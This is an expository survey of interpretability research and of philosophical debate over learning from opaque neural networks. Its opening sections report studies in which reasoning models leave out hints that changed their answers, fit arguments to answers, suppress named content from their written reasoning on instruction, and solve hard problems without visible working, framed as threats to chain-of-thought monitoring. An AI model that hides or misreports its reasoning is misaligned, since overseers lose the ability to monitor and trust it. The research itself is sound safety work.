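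Another approach is to plant a hint and check whether the model's written reasoning mentions it. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured option A. In cases where the hint changed the model's answer to the one it suggested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 39%. In the remaining cases, the reasoning left out something that had changed the answer. Both models are now old, and omitting a hint is only one kind of unfaithfulness, so these rates do not measure how faithful written reasoning is in general.

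Models also reason unfaithfully without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) tests for this with pairs of opposite questions, such as whether one river is longer than another and whether it is shorter. If a model answers yes to both and changes its argument between them, it has probably fitted the argument to the answer. The paper finds that reasoning models are generally more faithful than others, but not entirely faithful.

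A model's chain of thought can be useful even when it is incomplete. According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, reading it can reveal misbehaviour far more effectively than looking at the model's actions and outputs alone. *Monitorability*, the degree to which an observer can detect a particular kind of behaviour, is therefore separate from faithfulness. A chain of thought might record every step of a calculation, and so look faithful, but omit the reason for doing it, which the observer needs to know.

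### Reasoning that nobody wrote down

A written explanation is more likely to be complete if the model cannot solve the problem without writing, but models are getting better at doing so. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures how long people need to answer questions that a model gets right half the time with no written reasoning. That time was about three minutes for GPT-5.5, and across frontier models it had doubled roughly every year since 2019.

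GPT-6 Astra then far exceeded that trend. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that in tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the model solved mathematics problems without writing down any working. These problems would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. No model AISI had tested before got beyond problems that take about six minutes. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* uses Redwood's broader set of tasks and gives a probable range of 15 to 40 minutes. This estimate is rough because the model solves nearly everything in the set.

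AISI also instructed models to leave particular content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones, but still struggled to keep it up over tens of thousands of words. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), concludes that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected. The tests show that models can omit reasoning on request, but don't measure how often they do so unasked.

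OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) traces models' ability to reason without writing and their ability to control their written reasoning to different parts of development. Models reason better without writing when their initial training makes them better at predicting text, and some design changes have the same effect. Control over written reasoning can increase with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, and with training on text that other models produced. Earlier OpenAI tests found that models had surprisingly little control over their reasoning, and that this control decreased with further training after the initial stage. The effect of this later training therefore seems to depend on how developers do it.

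## Can taking a network apart show how it works?

Mechanistic interpretability studies the steps a network takes between input and output, while post hoc explanations mostly compare the outputs with the inputs. Researchers have taken mechanistic interpretability furthest in very small networks, where they can examine every weight and test their conclusions by changing the network.

### A network that adds on circles

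In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer to add two whole numbers modulo 113, which means finding the remainder after dividing their sum by 113. For 50 and 80, the sum is 130, so the answer is 17. The network has one attention layer, which combines information about the two numbers, followed by 512 ReLU units. It scores each of the 113 possible answers and predicts the one with the highest score. The researchers trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest.

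They worked out from the weights that the network places numbers on circles. At frequency k, the number a sits k × a/113 turns around the circle. The network relies on the five frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. At frequency 14, the number 50 sits 700/113 turns around, or six full turns plus 70 degrees. The number 80 sits nine full turns plus 328 degrees around. Adding 70 and 328 degrees gives 398 degrees, which is 38 degrees past a full turn, the position of 17. This works because full turns don't change a position on a circle, just as multiples of 113 don't change the remainder.

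The network stores each position as two coordinates, the cosine and sine of its angle. It combines them using an identity from school trigonometry:

cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

For the two angles above, this gives 0.34 × 0.85 + 0.94 × 0.53, or about 0.79, which is the cosine of 38 degrees. A similar identity gives the sine. A candidate answer's score at each frequency is the cosine of the angle between its position and that of the sum. The table compares the correct answer, 17, with 25, assuming for simplicity that all five frequencies count equally.

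| Frequency | Score for 17 | Score for 25 |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 0.998 |
| 35 | 1 | −0.990 |
| 41 | 1 | 0.819 |
| 42 | 1 | 0.986 |
| 52 | 1 | −0.418 |
| Total | 5 | 1.395 |

At frequency 14, the answers 17 and 25 score almost the same because they are next to each other on that circle. The other circles arrange the numbers differently, so 25 has a much lower total score than 17.

A formula can match what a network outputs without matching how the network works, so Nanda and colleagues also changed parts of the network and measured the loss, the error that training reduces. Replacing 433 of the 512 units with formulas that each use a single frequency raised the loss by only 3% and left the accuracy unchanged. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output scores raised the loss considerably, while removing everything except those five lowered it by 70%. When they removed the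 ten directions in the space of unit activities that carry the cosines and sines for the five frequencies, the loss rose to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 from treating all answers as equally likely. Like the network from which Lemos and colleagues extracted Newton's law, this one computed a slightly noisy version of a simple formula.

The mechanism also explained a delay in the network's learning. The network soon fitted its training pairs perfectly but did badly on new pairs until it had gone through the data about 10,000 times, when its accuracy on them rose quickly to almost 100%. Researchers call this late improvement *grokking*. Nanda and colleagues tracked the five frequencies and found that the circular method had been forming gradually since about the 1,400th pass. Accuracy on new pairs jumped only later, when weight decay, which keeps shrinking the weights during training, removed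 the memorised answers.

### The Clock and the Pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained similar networks to add modulo 59 and reported that some used a different method. They call the method described above the Clock and the new one the Pizza. A Pizza network averages the two numbers' positions on the circle, which gives a point inside it.

A clock face shows why this helps. The midpoint between 2 and 4 lies in the direction of 3, and so does the midpoint between 1 and 5. The midpoint between 7 and 11 lies in the direction of 9. All three pairs add up to 6 modulo 12, and their midpoints all lie on the line from 3 to 9. Each answer has its own line through the centre, so the network only needs to find the right line. ReLU units can do this without multiplying anything, because R(z) + R(−z) is the absolute value of z, which is the same on both sides of the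 centre. The method fails when two numbers are directly opposite each other. For example, 1 and 7 have a different sum from 2 and 8, but both pairs have their midpoint at the centre.

Zhong and colleagues used this weakness to tell the two methods apart. In a network whose attention layer treated both numbers equally, the correct answer's score depended strongly on how far apart the numbers were, as expected of the Pizza method. This network was right for 32.8% of pairs with only one of its circles left and 91.4% with three, since numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. In a network with ordinary attention, the score depended much less on distance, and the network made no errors with three circles. Strengthening the attention layer made networks more likely to use the Clock, while widening them made the Pizza more likely. Of the one-layer networks that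 learned the task perfectly, only about 34% arranged the numbers in circles.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, deny that the Clock and the Pizza are different methods. They studied two of the trained networks that Zhong and colleagues had released, treating all the units with the same frequency as a group. In both networks, the inputs to these units formed a flat disc, the shape that adding or averaging two positions produces. They conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally.

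The interventions by Nanda and colleagues showed that the network needs five frequencies and that products of cosines and sines appear in its unit activities. They cannot settle whether the attention layer did the multiplying, because a ReLU that receives a sum can also create something close to a product, much as squaring x + y creates the term 2xy.

The accounts agree better at a more abstract level. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) compare the networks' method to the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from several of its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. Each circle provides similar but less precise information. Frequency 14 leaves 9, 17 and 25 almost tied, and frequency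 35 rules out 9 and 25. They prove that the number of frequencies a network needs grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. For a modulus of 113, their formula implies that six randomly chosen frequencies are enough to give the right answer a 95% chance of leading every other answer by more than a tenth of the maximum score.

In Creel's terms, researchers have good functional transparency for these networks because they know the general algorithm. They still disagree about how the layers carry it out, even though the task is one of the most thoroughly studied in the field and the networks have a single layer of ReLU units.

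### Separating features in larger models

Most units in the adding network respond to a single frequency, but superposition makes such neat matches rare in a language model. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to separate the overlapping features. Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, describe its two steps:

h = R(W₁x + b₁)

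x̂ = W₂h + b₂

Here x is the list of unit activities at some point in the model, and h is a longer list that gives the strength of each candidate feature. The second step uses these strengths to rebuild the activities as x̂. Training adjusts the weights W₁ and W₂ and the constants b₁ and b₂ to minimise

|x − x̂|² + λ(h₁ + h₂ + … + h_n)

The first term penalises inaccurate reconstruction. The second penalises the total strength of the features, which pushes the autoencoder to use as few of them as possible. The coefficient λ sets the balance between the two terms.

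The earlier example of three colours in two units shows what the penalty does. Red was the direction (1, 0), green (−0.5, 0.87) and blue (−0.5, −0.87). The activities (1, 0) could mean red at strength 1, or red at strength 2 with green and blue at strength 1 each. Both combinations give exactly these activities, but the strengths add up to 1 in the first and 4 in the second, so the penalty favours red alone. Researchers then name each feature by looking at the inputs that activate it most.

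The same penalty makes the features depend on the autoencoder used to find them. Red and green together give the activities (0.5, 0.87), at a total strength of 2. If they often occur together, an autoencoder with room for a fourth feature can add a "yellow" one in that direction and describe the pair at a strength of 1. Its user would conclude that the network represents yellow, while someone using a smaller autoencoder would find only red and green. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, cite evidence that such features are not the only way to divide up a model's activity. Cirillo and colleagues add that a concept someone is looking for is not guaranteed to be among them.

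Hu and colleagues also cite work that partly answers this objection. When autoencoders were trained separately on the same model, individual features were unstable, but the subspaces they occupied were reproducible. Two autoencoders can therefore find the same subspace but divide it into features differently. This suggests that groups of related features are more reliable than single ones.

### Tracing one answer through a model

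A list of features does not show how one feature leads to another. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) introduced Anthropic's method of the same name, which is meant to find these connections for one prompt at a time.

1. The researchers train a *transcoder*, which differs from an autoencoder in that it imitates what a layer does to its input instead of rebuilding the activities it receives. In their version, each feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the output of every layer from there on.
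2. They replace the model's ordinary units with these features. For the prompt under study, they add corrections for any remaining error and keep the attention layers' behaviour fixed, so that the replacement gives exactly the same output as the original.
3. They calculate how much each active feature contributes to each later one, by multiplying its activity by the weight of the connection. In the small forecasting network, unit A's activity of 3 and its outgoing weight of 0.8 would give a contribution of 2.4.
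4. They discard the weaker contributions. This typically leaves a tenth of the features and costs about 20% of the behaviour explained. What remains is an *attribution graph*, often with hundreds of features and tens of thousands of connections.
5. They group similar features by hand, label the groups and test the resulting story by changing those features in the original model.

Without the corrections in the second step, the best replacement for a small 18-layer model made the same top prediction as the original for the next word or word fragment in only half of the test cases. The test left out cases where the original was wrong or very confident. Nobody can interpret the corrections, so they measure how much the features fail to explain.

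In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024, using 30 million features. In one prompt, they asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated features for California found with a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model used an intermediate step, although the graph also contained a direct connection from Dallas to Austin.

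The researchers also prompted the model for a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active before the model began the second line, and when the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model ended the line with "habit". They found such planned words in about half of the poems they examined.

### How the model adds 36 and 59

Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 along two parallel paths, neither of which carries a digit from one column to the next. One path makes a rough estimate. Features for a number near 36 and another near 60 lead to a feature for sums near 92. The other path handles only the last digits. A feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9 leads to a feature for sums that end in 5. Combining a total near 92 with a last digit of 5 gives 95.

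When Lindsey and colleagues asked the model how it had added 36 and 59, it replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens. They attribute the mismatch between this explanation and the model's actual method to the different ways it learned to add and to explain addition. It learned to explain addition by imitating the many descriptions of the schoolbook method in its training text, whereas its own way of adding emerged from gradient descent. Nobody could have detected the mismatch by reading the explanation, because it correctly describes how to add the two numbers.

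The feature for 6 and 9 was also active in texts that contain no sums. In one list of references, the model had to predict the publication year of volume 36 of a journal whose first volume appeared in 1960. The year is 1959 + 36, or 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for two numbers ending in 9, the model's prediction changed to 1998. The explanation that worked for a plain addition problem therefore also correctly predicted the result in quite different text, which supports it more strongly than another sum would have.

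### How much the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues judged that the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. That figure is their impression, not a measured success rate, and the published cases come from the successes. Even in these cases, they say they found only a small fraction of what the model was doing. Because the method holds attention fixed, a graph shows what information moved from one word to another but not why it moved.

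Some interventions are also stronger evidence than others. When researchers change a feature, their procedure holds the earlier layers at the values they have set, so some of the effects on other features match the graph automatically. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in the model's output, such as the switch from Austin to Sacramento.

A graph can also oversimplify the model. A transcoder feature can contribute directly to much later layers, and the penalty on active features encourages the transcoder to leave out intermediate steps. The graph may then show one step where the model takes two. The output would be the same, so only intervening on the missing step could reveal the error.

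In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested sparse autoencoders on a practical task, detecting harmful intent in users' requests. Simple linear probes on the model's activations did better than probes on the autoencoder's features, particularly for kinds of request that had not appeared in training. The team therefore made research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

The result matters for detecting known problems, but linear probes, like those in the orbit experiments, find only what someone already knows to look for. Lindsey and colleagues accept that simpler tools such as probes may be enough to test a hypothesis, but argue that coming up with one is often harder. Few people, for example, would have thought to look for a feature for adding 6 and 9 in a list of references.

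### When several circuits pass the same test

A circuit is a set of connected parts that produces some behaviour. Researchers often support a proposed circuit by removing everything else and checking that the behaviour remains. More than one circuit can pass this test. Suppose a network with four hidden units must answer yes when exactly one of two inputs, x and y, is 1. It adds the results of two pairs of units, halves the total and answers yes if the result is above ¼:

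first pair: R(x + y) − 2R(x + y − 1)

second pair: R(x − y) + R(y − x)

Each pair gives 1 when exactly one input is 1, and 0 otherwise. If either pair is removed, the output is ½ or 0, and the remaining pair still gives every correct answer. One researcher could therefore report that the network counts the inputs that are 1 and makes a correction when both are, and another that it measures the difference between the inputs.

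Maxime Méloux and colleagues showed in 2025 that this problem is common in small networks trained on logical functions, for which they could list every candidate explanation. Several circuits could reproduce one network's behaviour, a single circuit could have several interpretations, and several algorithms could match the same network's internal states. The researchers suggest that a unique explanation may not be necessary for predicting or controlling what a network does. That standard is reasonable for engineers but less satisfactory for someone who wants to know why the network gave a particular answer, because the two descriptions above give different reasons.

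Better tests can narrow the choice. In the four-unit network, removing each pair in turn would show that neither is necessary, which correctly suggests that the network does both. Hu and colleagues recommend stating what operation a part performs and predicting which later quantities should and should not change when someone interferes with it. They distinguish this from showing only that a part matters.

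Cirillo and colleagues ran a sound-classifying network on a recording of rain, but replaced the activities of one component in its first block with those from a recording of a vacuum cleaner. The score for "vacuum cleaner" rose from 0.002 to 7.753, and the network changed its answer. The same replacement worked in the second and third blocks, but not in later ones. The experiment shows that the early blocks matter for the answer, but not what any of them computes. Removing a part can also make it seem less important than it is. Hu and colleagues cite language models in which later parts partly compensate for the loss.

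### Whether large models have readable mechanisms

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argued in 2025 that the whole approach is misguided. They see large models as complex systems, like brains or the weather, whose behaviour depends on many weak interactions. They think a complete account of such a system in terms of its smallest parts would be too long for a person to grasp, so they would rather study large-scale patterns in a model's activity.

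Some of the field's own findings support them. Lindsey and colleagues say their most consistent finding is the complexity behind even simple responses, and that only an overwhelmingly large graph could describe the mechanisms faithfully. Suzuki and Wang's theorem on short and completely faithful explanations also supports them.

But a network that looks complex at one level can be regular at another. The adding network produces 113 scores for each of 12,769 pairs, more than 1.4 million in all, and a sum of five waves accounts for 95% of their variation. Simon and colleagues expect to find such regularities in deep learning generally, and they compare mechanistic interpretability to biology. Biologists can explain how a valve keeps blood flowing in one direction without explaining the whole body. Researchers can likewise answer a specific question about one output by intervening on the Texas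 features, even though most of the model remains unexplained.

However, modular addition is weak evidence against Hendrycks and Hiscott, because it has a short mathematical description and nobody knows of one for conversation or medical diagnosis. Nanda and colleagues noted that their analysis took much manual work and that larger models use more circuits for harder tasks. The evidence so far supports partial explanations of particular outputs in large models, and fairly complete explanations only for small networks doing simple tasks.

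Researchers disagree about what this work should aim for. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) distinguish six orientations. "Ambitious" work seeks a complete understanding of a model's mechanisms, while "pragmatic" work judges a method by how well it performs on tasks that stand in for practical safety problems. Other orientations include studying how mechanisms form during training and using AI systems to automate the analysis. Barez, Wu and colleagues ask whether understanding how models work makes them safer, and say it is not yet clear that current methods can deal with the most serious failures that behavioural tests miss. They also report calls for stricter scientific standards, including reproducible and falsifiable claims. Cirillo and colleagues list heavy computing requirements and poor performance on unfamiliar kinds of data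 among the field's limitations.

### From a mechanism in the network to the world

Even a complete account of how a network works explains only the network. Hu and colleagues distinguish finding out how a model works from using it to learn about the field its data came from. For the second, they treat a mechanism found in a model as a source of hypotheses. For example, it might suggest that two quantities interact in a certain way, which researchers could then test with new data, measurements or experiments that do not depend on the model.

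They require this outside evidence because a model may predict its data by a different process from the one that produced the data. In modular addition, both processes are known. The correct answers in the training data come from adding two numbers and taking the remainder, while the network trained on them uses cosines and sines at five frequencies. Someone who had only the network could understand its mechanism correctly and still be wrong about how the training answers were produced.

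## Can scientists learn from a network they do not understand?

Scientists use neural networks to study diseases, knots, proteins and the mind, though they rarely know the mechanism inside a network. Philosophers disagree about how much this ignorance matters when there is good evidence from outside the network.

### Evidence that connects a model to the world

In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (2022), Sullivan argues that *link uncertainty*, not opacity, stops scientists from understanding a phenomenon with a network. Link uncertainty is a lack of evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon.

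Sullivan begins with Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, which is easy to follow. Two kinds of coin sit on a board, and a coin stays where it is if at least 30% of its neighbours are of its own kind. Otherwise it moves to the nearest free square. A coin with eight neighbours stays if three of them match it (37.5%) and moves if only two do (25%). The rule doesn't require a coin to match most of its neighbours, but the board still ends up segregated.

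Schelling's model shows how mild preferences could segregate a city, which philosophers call a *how-possibly* explanation. It does not show that they segregated any actual city, since institutional racism might have done so instead. Limited evidence that preferences are a real cause came only years later. Nobody could have found that evidence by studying the model more closely, whether they ran it on a computer or with coins on a chessboard.

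Sullivan then compares three networks. One identifies melanoma, a skin cancer, from photographs of moles. Doctors already have extensive evidence connecting a mole's appearance with cancer, so they can use the network to understand why a particular mole needs a biopsy.

Deep Patient, a network trained on the records of about 700,000 patients, predicted 78 medical problems more accurately than competing models but did unexpectedly badly on uncomplicated diabetes. Its developers suspected this was because doctors screen for diabetes at routine check-ups, so having had the test reveals little about who will become ill. Sullivan infers that the network relies partly on doctors' earlier decisions to order tests, rather than on the causes of disease.

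The link between network and phenomenon is weakest for a network that classifies sexual orientation from photographs on dating websites. Given five photographs each of a gay person and a straight person, it correctly identified the gay person in 91% of pairs of men and 83% of pairs of women. Its developers cited this result as support for a theory that hormones before birth affect both orientation and facial features. But the network also responded to grooming and to conventions for profile pictures, which have nothing to do with those hormones.

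Sullivan considers the three networks equally opaque and concludes that the link makes the difference. The melanoma case supports this less than it seems to, because the doctor learns why a biopsy makes sense, not why moles become cancerous. Existing knowledge about moles also supplies most of the explanation. In reply to a similar worry, Sullivan argues that Schelling's model remains useful after researchers have confirmed the link, since it still shows how preferences lead to segregation. This reply works for a model whose rule anyone can state, but it is less clear what a network would add.

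### Can anyone judge the link without understanding the network?

Beisbart and the philosopher Tim Räz agree that a weak link limits understanding, but they deny that opacity is harmless. Comparing equally opaque networks cannot show that opacity has no effect. Three plants in the same poor soil may grow to different heights because they get different amounts of water, but the soil still affects their growth.

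Räz and Beisbart also reject one of Sullivan's analogies, in which a climate scientist uses a program that calculates factorials, such as 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24, and does not need to know which method it uses. They object that the scientist does know what a factorial is. Nobody has a comparable description of what an image network computes. There are about 10^236 possible black-and-white images of 28 by 28 pixels, and no short rule identifies which of them show a 7. Unlike Schelling's rule, which can be stated in one sentence, the network's own rule is too complicated to state.

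Sullivan accepts that scientists could learn little from a model if they knew only its inputs and outputs. But developers also know how they trained and tested a network, and saliency maps can show that it relies on the wrong part of an image. Räz and Beisbart find this insufficient because each map covers a single image and some mapping methods fail the randomisation tests described earlier. If scientists don't know what a network relies on, they cannot rule out that it uses a misleading pattern like the one between asthma and survival from pneumonia.

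Räz and Beisbart allow that an opaque network can reveal correlations and suggest research, but they hold that *explanatory* understanding requires something close to a correct explanation. They also deny that Deep Patient offers even a how-possibly explanation of disease. Deep Patient shows that a single model can predict many diseases from medical records, but this does not identify a possible cause of any of them.

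Their most important point is that link uncertainty and opacity are not independent. Sullivan's own examples support this. In them, researchers discover the weak link by learning something about the network, such as its reliance on grooming or on doctors' decisions to order tests.

Räz and Beisbart hope that a better theory of generalisation would help scientists learn from networks, because a network that provably does well on new data would be less likely to rely on misleading correlations. But a guarantee of accuracy on new data would not reveal a misleading correlation that also holds in the new data, such as the asthma pattern. Scientists need to know which properties of the data the particular network they are using relies on, and they may be able to find out without a general theory of deep learning.

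### Suggestions that mathematicians can prove

Duede thinks philosophers have worried too much about opacity because they have not looked at how scientists use networks. Philosophers of science have long distinguished between the *context of discovery*, in which someone arrives at an idea, and the *context of justification*, in which others assess the evidence for it. Opacity is a serious problem if scientists present a network's output as a finding, but it does little harm if the output only suggests an idea that they then test by other means.

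One of Duede's examples comes from the mathematics of knots, which are closed loops in space. Mathematicians describe a knot by its invariants, quantities that stay the same however the loop moves, as long as it isn't cut. Some invariants are geometric, such as the volume of the space around the knot, measured in a particular curved geometry. Others are algebraic, such as the signature, a whole number. In 2021, Alex Davies and colleagues suspected that the two kinds were connected but did not know how.

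The researchers trained a network to predict a knot's signature from its geometric invariants. It was right about 78% of the time, against 25% by chance, so a connection seemed likely. They then calculated how strongly the network's error responded to small changes in each input, averaged over the training examples. The error was most sensitive to three inputs: a number λ and the real and imaginary parts of a complex number μ. The mathematicians combined these into a new quantity, the *natural slope*, which is the real part of λ/μ. For example, if λ is 24 and μ is 1 + i, then λ/μ is 12 − 12i and the slope is 12.

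Their first conjecture about the slope and the signature failed for some specially constructed knots. They revised it and proved that there is a constant c such that, for every knot K of the kind they studied,

|2σ(K) − slope(K)| ≤ c × vol(K) / inj(K)³

Here σ is the signature, vol is the volume, and inj is the injectivity radius, which is small if the space around the knot is very narrow somewhere. A knot with a slope of 12 should therefore have a signature of roughly 6, but the signature can be further from 6 if the volume is large or the injectivity radius is small.

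The proof does not depend on the network. Attributions can be misleading, as Bilodeau and colleagues showed, but here a misleading one would only have wasted the mathematicians' time. Duede adds that they could have found the important inputs without attributions, by testing different combinations. The theorem and its proof contain what they learned about knots, and they did not have to interpret any weights.

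Since then, networks have gone from suggesting conjectures to proving them. In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI also published a version of the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Mathematicians can therefore accept the theorem without knowing how the models found it. To learn which ideas make the proof work and where else those ideas might apply, they still have to study the proof, but they don't have to study the models.

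### Aftershocks and proteins

Scientists who study the physical world cannot settle a question by proof, so Duede also discusses a network that Phoebe DeVries and colleagues trained in 2018 to forecast where aftershocks follow an earthquake. The network had an AUC of 0.85, while the best available theory had 0.583. The researchers compared the network's forecasts with maps of known physical quantities and found three measures of stress that accounted for nearly all the variation in the forecasts. None was among the network's inputs or outputs. Geophysicists could then test these quantities against earthquakes directly, without finding out whether the network represented them.

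In 2019, Arnaud Mignan and Marco Broccardo reported that a model with only two parameters matched the network's score. Their result casts doubt on the need for a deep network in this problem, but not on testing the suggested quantities separately. Even a quantity that passes such a test may only correlate with where aftershocks occur, without causing them.

Duede treats protein structure prediction differently, because biologists often use the predicted structures as findings. According to *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, the AlphaFold database contains predicted structures for more than 200 million proteins, and AlphaFold 3 also predicts how proteins join with other molecules. Laboratories can determine individual structures by experiment, but not hundreds of millions of them, so for most proteins biologists have to rely on how well the network has done on structures that laboratories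 have already determined.

Even a perfectly accurate prediction of a protein's shape does not explain how the protein folds. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. AlphaFold predicts the final shape, but not the order in which parts of the chain come together or the forces that move them.

A protein's predicted shape can still help to explain how a drug works. If the drug blocks the protein by fitting into a pocket on its surface, the shape of the pocket is part of the explanation. A chemist needs evidence that the predicted shape is correct, but does not need to know how AlphaFold produced it. The opacity of a network therefore matters less when its output is one fact in an explanation that scientists build from other knowledge.

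### Ten million human choices

Psychologists face a harder problem with networks that predict behaviour, because they want to explain that behaviour. In July 2025, Binz, Akata and colleagues introduced Centaur in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta, on text versions of 160 experiments containing 10,681,650 choices by 60,092 people. They left the original weights unchanged and trained an added set 0.15% as large.

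For each choice, Centaur takes as input a description of the task and what the participant has done so far, then assigns a probability to each possible response. Its error is −ln p, where p is the probability it gave the actual response, so lower is better. On participants who were not in the training data, its average error was 0.44, compared with 0.58 for Llama without fine-tuning and 0.56 for specialist psychological models. The geometric average of the probabilities given to people's actual choices was therefore about 64% for Centaur, 56% for Llama and 57% for the specialist models. Centaur did better than the specialist models in all but one experiment.

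Binz and colleagues also tested Centaur on experiments unlike those in its training data:

| What was new | Centaur | Llama | Specialist model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The story around a familiar task | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| A choice among three options | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | None |

The second test was fairly close to the training data, which included similar games with two options and with more than three. Even so, Centaur did more than memorise particular experiments. Binz and colleagues say the next step is to turn the model into a unified theory of human cognition.

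### What Centaur's accuracy is evidence for

Bowers and colleagues, in *Centaur: A model without a theory*, value the collection of experiments but doubt that Centaur contributes much to such a theory. They argue that it has not faced severe tests, lacks basic limits of human cognition, and behaves in wildly implausible ways when researchers make simple changes to an experiment or give it absurd instructions. They add that it would be unclear what psychologists had learned even if Centaur behaved like a person in those cases.

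A severe test of a claim is one that the claim would probably fail if it were false. Error Statistics' *Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)* (2026) describes how Bowers and colleagues earlier used this idea to question whether image networks recognise objects as people do. Many image networks rely more on texture than on shape, while people do the opposite. A picture of a cat with an elephant's skin can reveal this difference, but an ordinary photograph of a cat cannot, because it shows a cat's shape and fur together.

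Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, gave Centaur a harder test on the four tasks where it had predicted people best. In one version, they removed the instructions but kept the record of what happened. In another, they kept only the participants' key presses. In a third, they replaced the instructions with an order to always answer J.

Centaur did worse in all three versions than with the original text, so it used some of the missing information. But it still predicted people's choices better than the specialist models on all four tasks when the instructions were missing or misleading, and on two of the four when it was given only key presses. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur does not truly understand the instructions and relies on superficial statistical patterns.

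Key presses alone can be very informative. Suppose people repeat their previous choice 80% of the time. A model that uses only this tendency would have an average error of about 0.50, compared with 0.69 for guessing between two keys. It would beat the specialist models' overall average of 0.56 without any information about the task. People do tend to repeat choices, and a good predictor should use this, but it does not explain how they weigh the options.

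The misleading instruction is weaker evidence against Centaur, because Centaur is meant to predict what the participants did, and they never received the order to press J. If the record shows a participant pressing other keys, ignoring the order is a sensible way to predict that participant's next choice.

Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, question what a close fit shows about mechanisms. They described the two-step task, a standard experiment on learning from rewards, to other language models without training them on it. Some predicted people's choices about as well as Centaur. Binz and colleagues had found that fine-tuning helped Centaur's internal activity predict brain recordings better, but Da Pelo and colleagues report that models without such fine-tuning can also match those recordings closely. Neither kind of match is therefore good evidence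 that Centaur makes decisions as people do.

Similarly, *Not Even Wrong* (Orr, Cranford and colleagues, 2025) describes Centaur as a step towards "a unified model of behavior sans cognition". Such a model could still be useful. Musslick (2025) compares a reliable simulator of participants to AlphaFold, since psychologists could use it to try out experiments before recruiting anyone. But the simulator would have to respond realistically to changes that nobody has yet tried on people, and Bowers and colleagues find Centaur unreliable at this.

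### Using Centaur to improve a readable theory

Besides using Centaur for prediction, Binz and colleagues used it to find mistakes in a theory that people can read. They did this in an experiment where participants chose between two products, each of which had been rated as good or bad by four experts of differing reliability.

The researchers first gave the participants' choices to DeepSeek-R1, another language model, to generate an explanation. According to this explanation, people choose the product with more good ratings and, if there is a tie, follow the most reliable expert. The researchers turned this rule into a formal model and compared it with others using the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which is lower for models that fit the data closely with few parameters. The rule scored 181.7, better than the three strategies in the original study but worse than Centaur, which scored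 72.5.

The researchers then looked at choices that Centaur predicted well but the rule did not. In one, the most reliable expert and the least reliable one rated product A as good, while every expert except the most reliable rated product B as good. The rule predicts B, which has three good ratings to A's two, but the participant chose A. The other cases had the same pattern, with a more reliable expert favouring the product that had fewer good ratings.

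This suggested that people consider the reliable expert's opinion even when there is no tie. The researchers replaced the strict rule with a weighted average of the two considerations, and the AIC fell to 71.7, slightly better than Centaur's. Unlike Centaur, the new model is an explicit hypothesis about how people might reach a decision.

Here the researchers used Centaur in the way Duede recommends. It showed which choices were predictable in principle, so they knew which of the rule's errors were worth studying. They did not need to know how Centaur predicted the choices. Because the researchers revised the rule after looking at participants' choices, success in predicting the choices of new participants would be stronger evidence for it. Even that would not show that people consciously weigh these two considerations, since a different process could lead to the same choices.

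### Prediction and understanding in neuroscience

Chirimuuta argues that accurate models of the brain tend to give less understanding, drawing on research that decodes arm movements from the activity of neurons in the motor cortex. A method from 1986 treats each neuron as an arrow pointing in the direction of movement that it responds to most. The arrow's length depends on how active the neuron is, and the sum of the arrows gives the direction of the arm's movement. If a neuron that prefers rightward movement is 3 units above its normal activity and one that prefers upward movement is 4 units above, the sum points about 53 degrees above horizontal. A scientist can easily see how a change in either neuron's activity would alter the result.

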